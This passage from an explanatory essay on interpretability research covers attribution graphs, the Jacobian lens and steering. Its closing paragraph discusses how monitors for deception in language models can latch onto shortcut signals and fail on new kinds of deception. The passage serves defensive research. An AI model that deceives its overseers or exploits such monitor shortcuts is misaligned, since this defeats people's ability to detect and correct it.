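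Researchers are still developing these tools. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, describes how people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a new kind of sparse autoencoder. Other tools try to identify what a model is representing without tracing how it got there. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses a table of weights at each layer to convert internal activity into a list of concepts. Researchers make the table by averaging how later activity responds to small changes at many positions in many texts. The October edition of *Circuits Updates* presents an improved version that leaves out the noisiest cases and more reliably finds the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning. A lens like this might show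 that a model is representing Texas, but researchers would still need an intervention to find out whether the answer depends on that representation.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by working backwards from their uses, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change before they had them. This is a good reason for some people to keep working on full mechanistic explanations, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide this month whether to release a model. The two programmes also overlap, because even someone who only wants to control a model can benefit from knowing a little of its mechanism. In the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer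 the model's behaviour.

Steering and monitoring have to work in untested situations, where an incomplete explanation is most risky. A monitor that detects deception in known examples may be responding to something that merely accompanies deception in those examples, as the language models' information about word length accompanied the sounds of speech. Researchers can look for such shortcuts by testing the monitor on new kinds of deception and checking what it responds to inside the model. They can do this without explaining every weight, but they need to know whether the signal they are monitoring has anything to do with how the model deceives.
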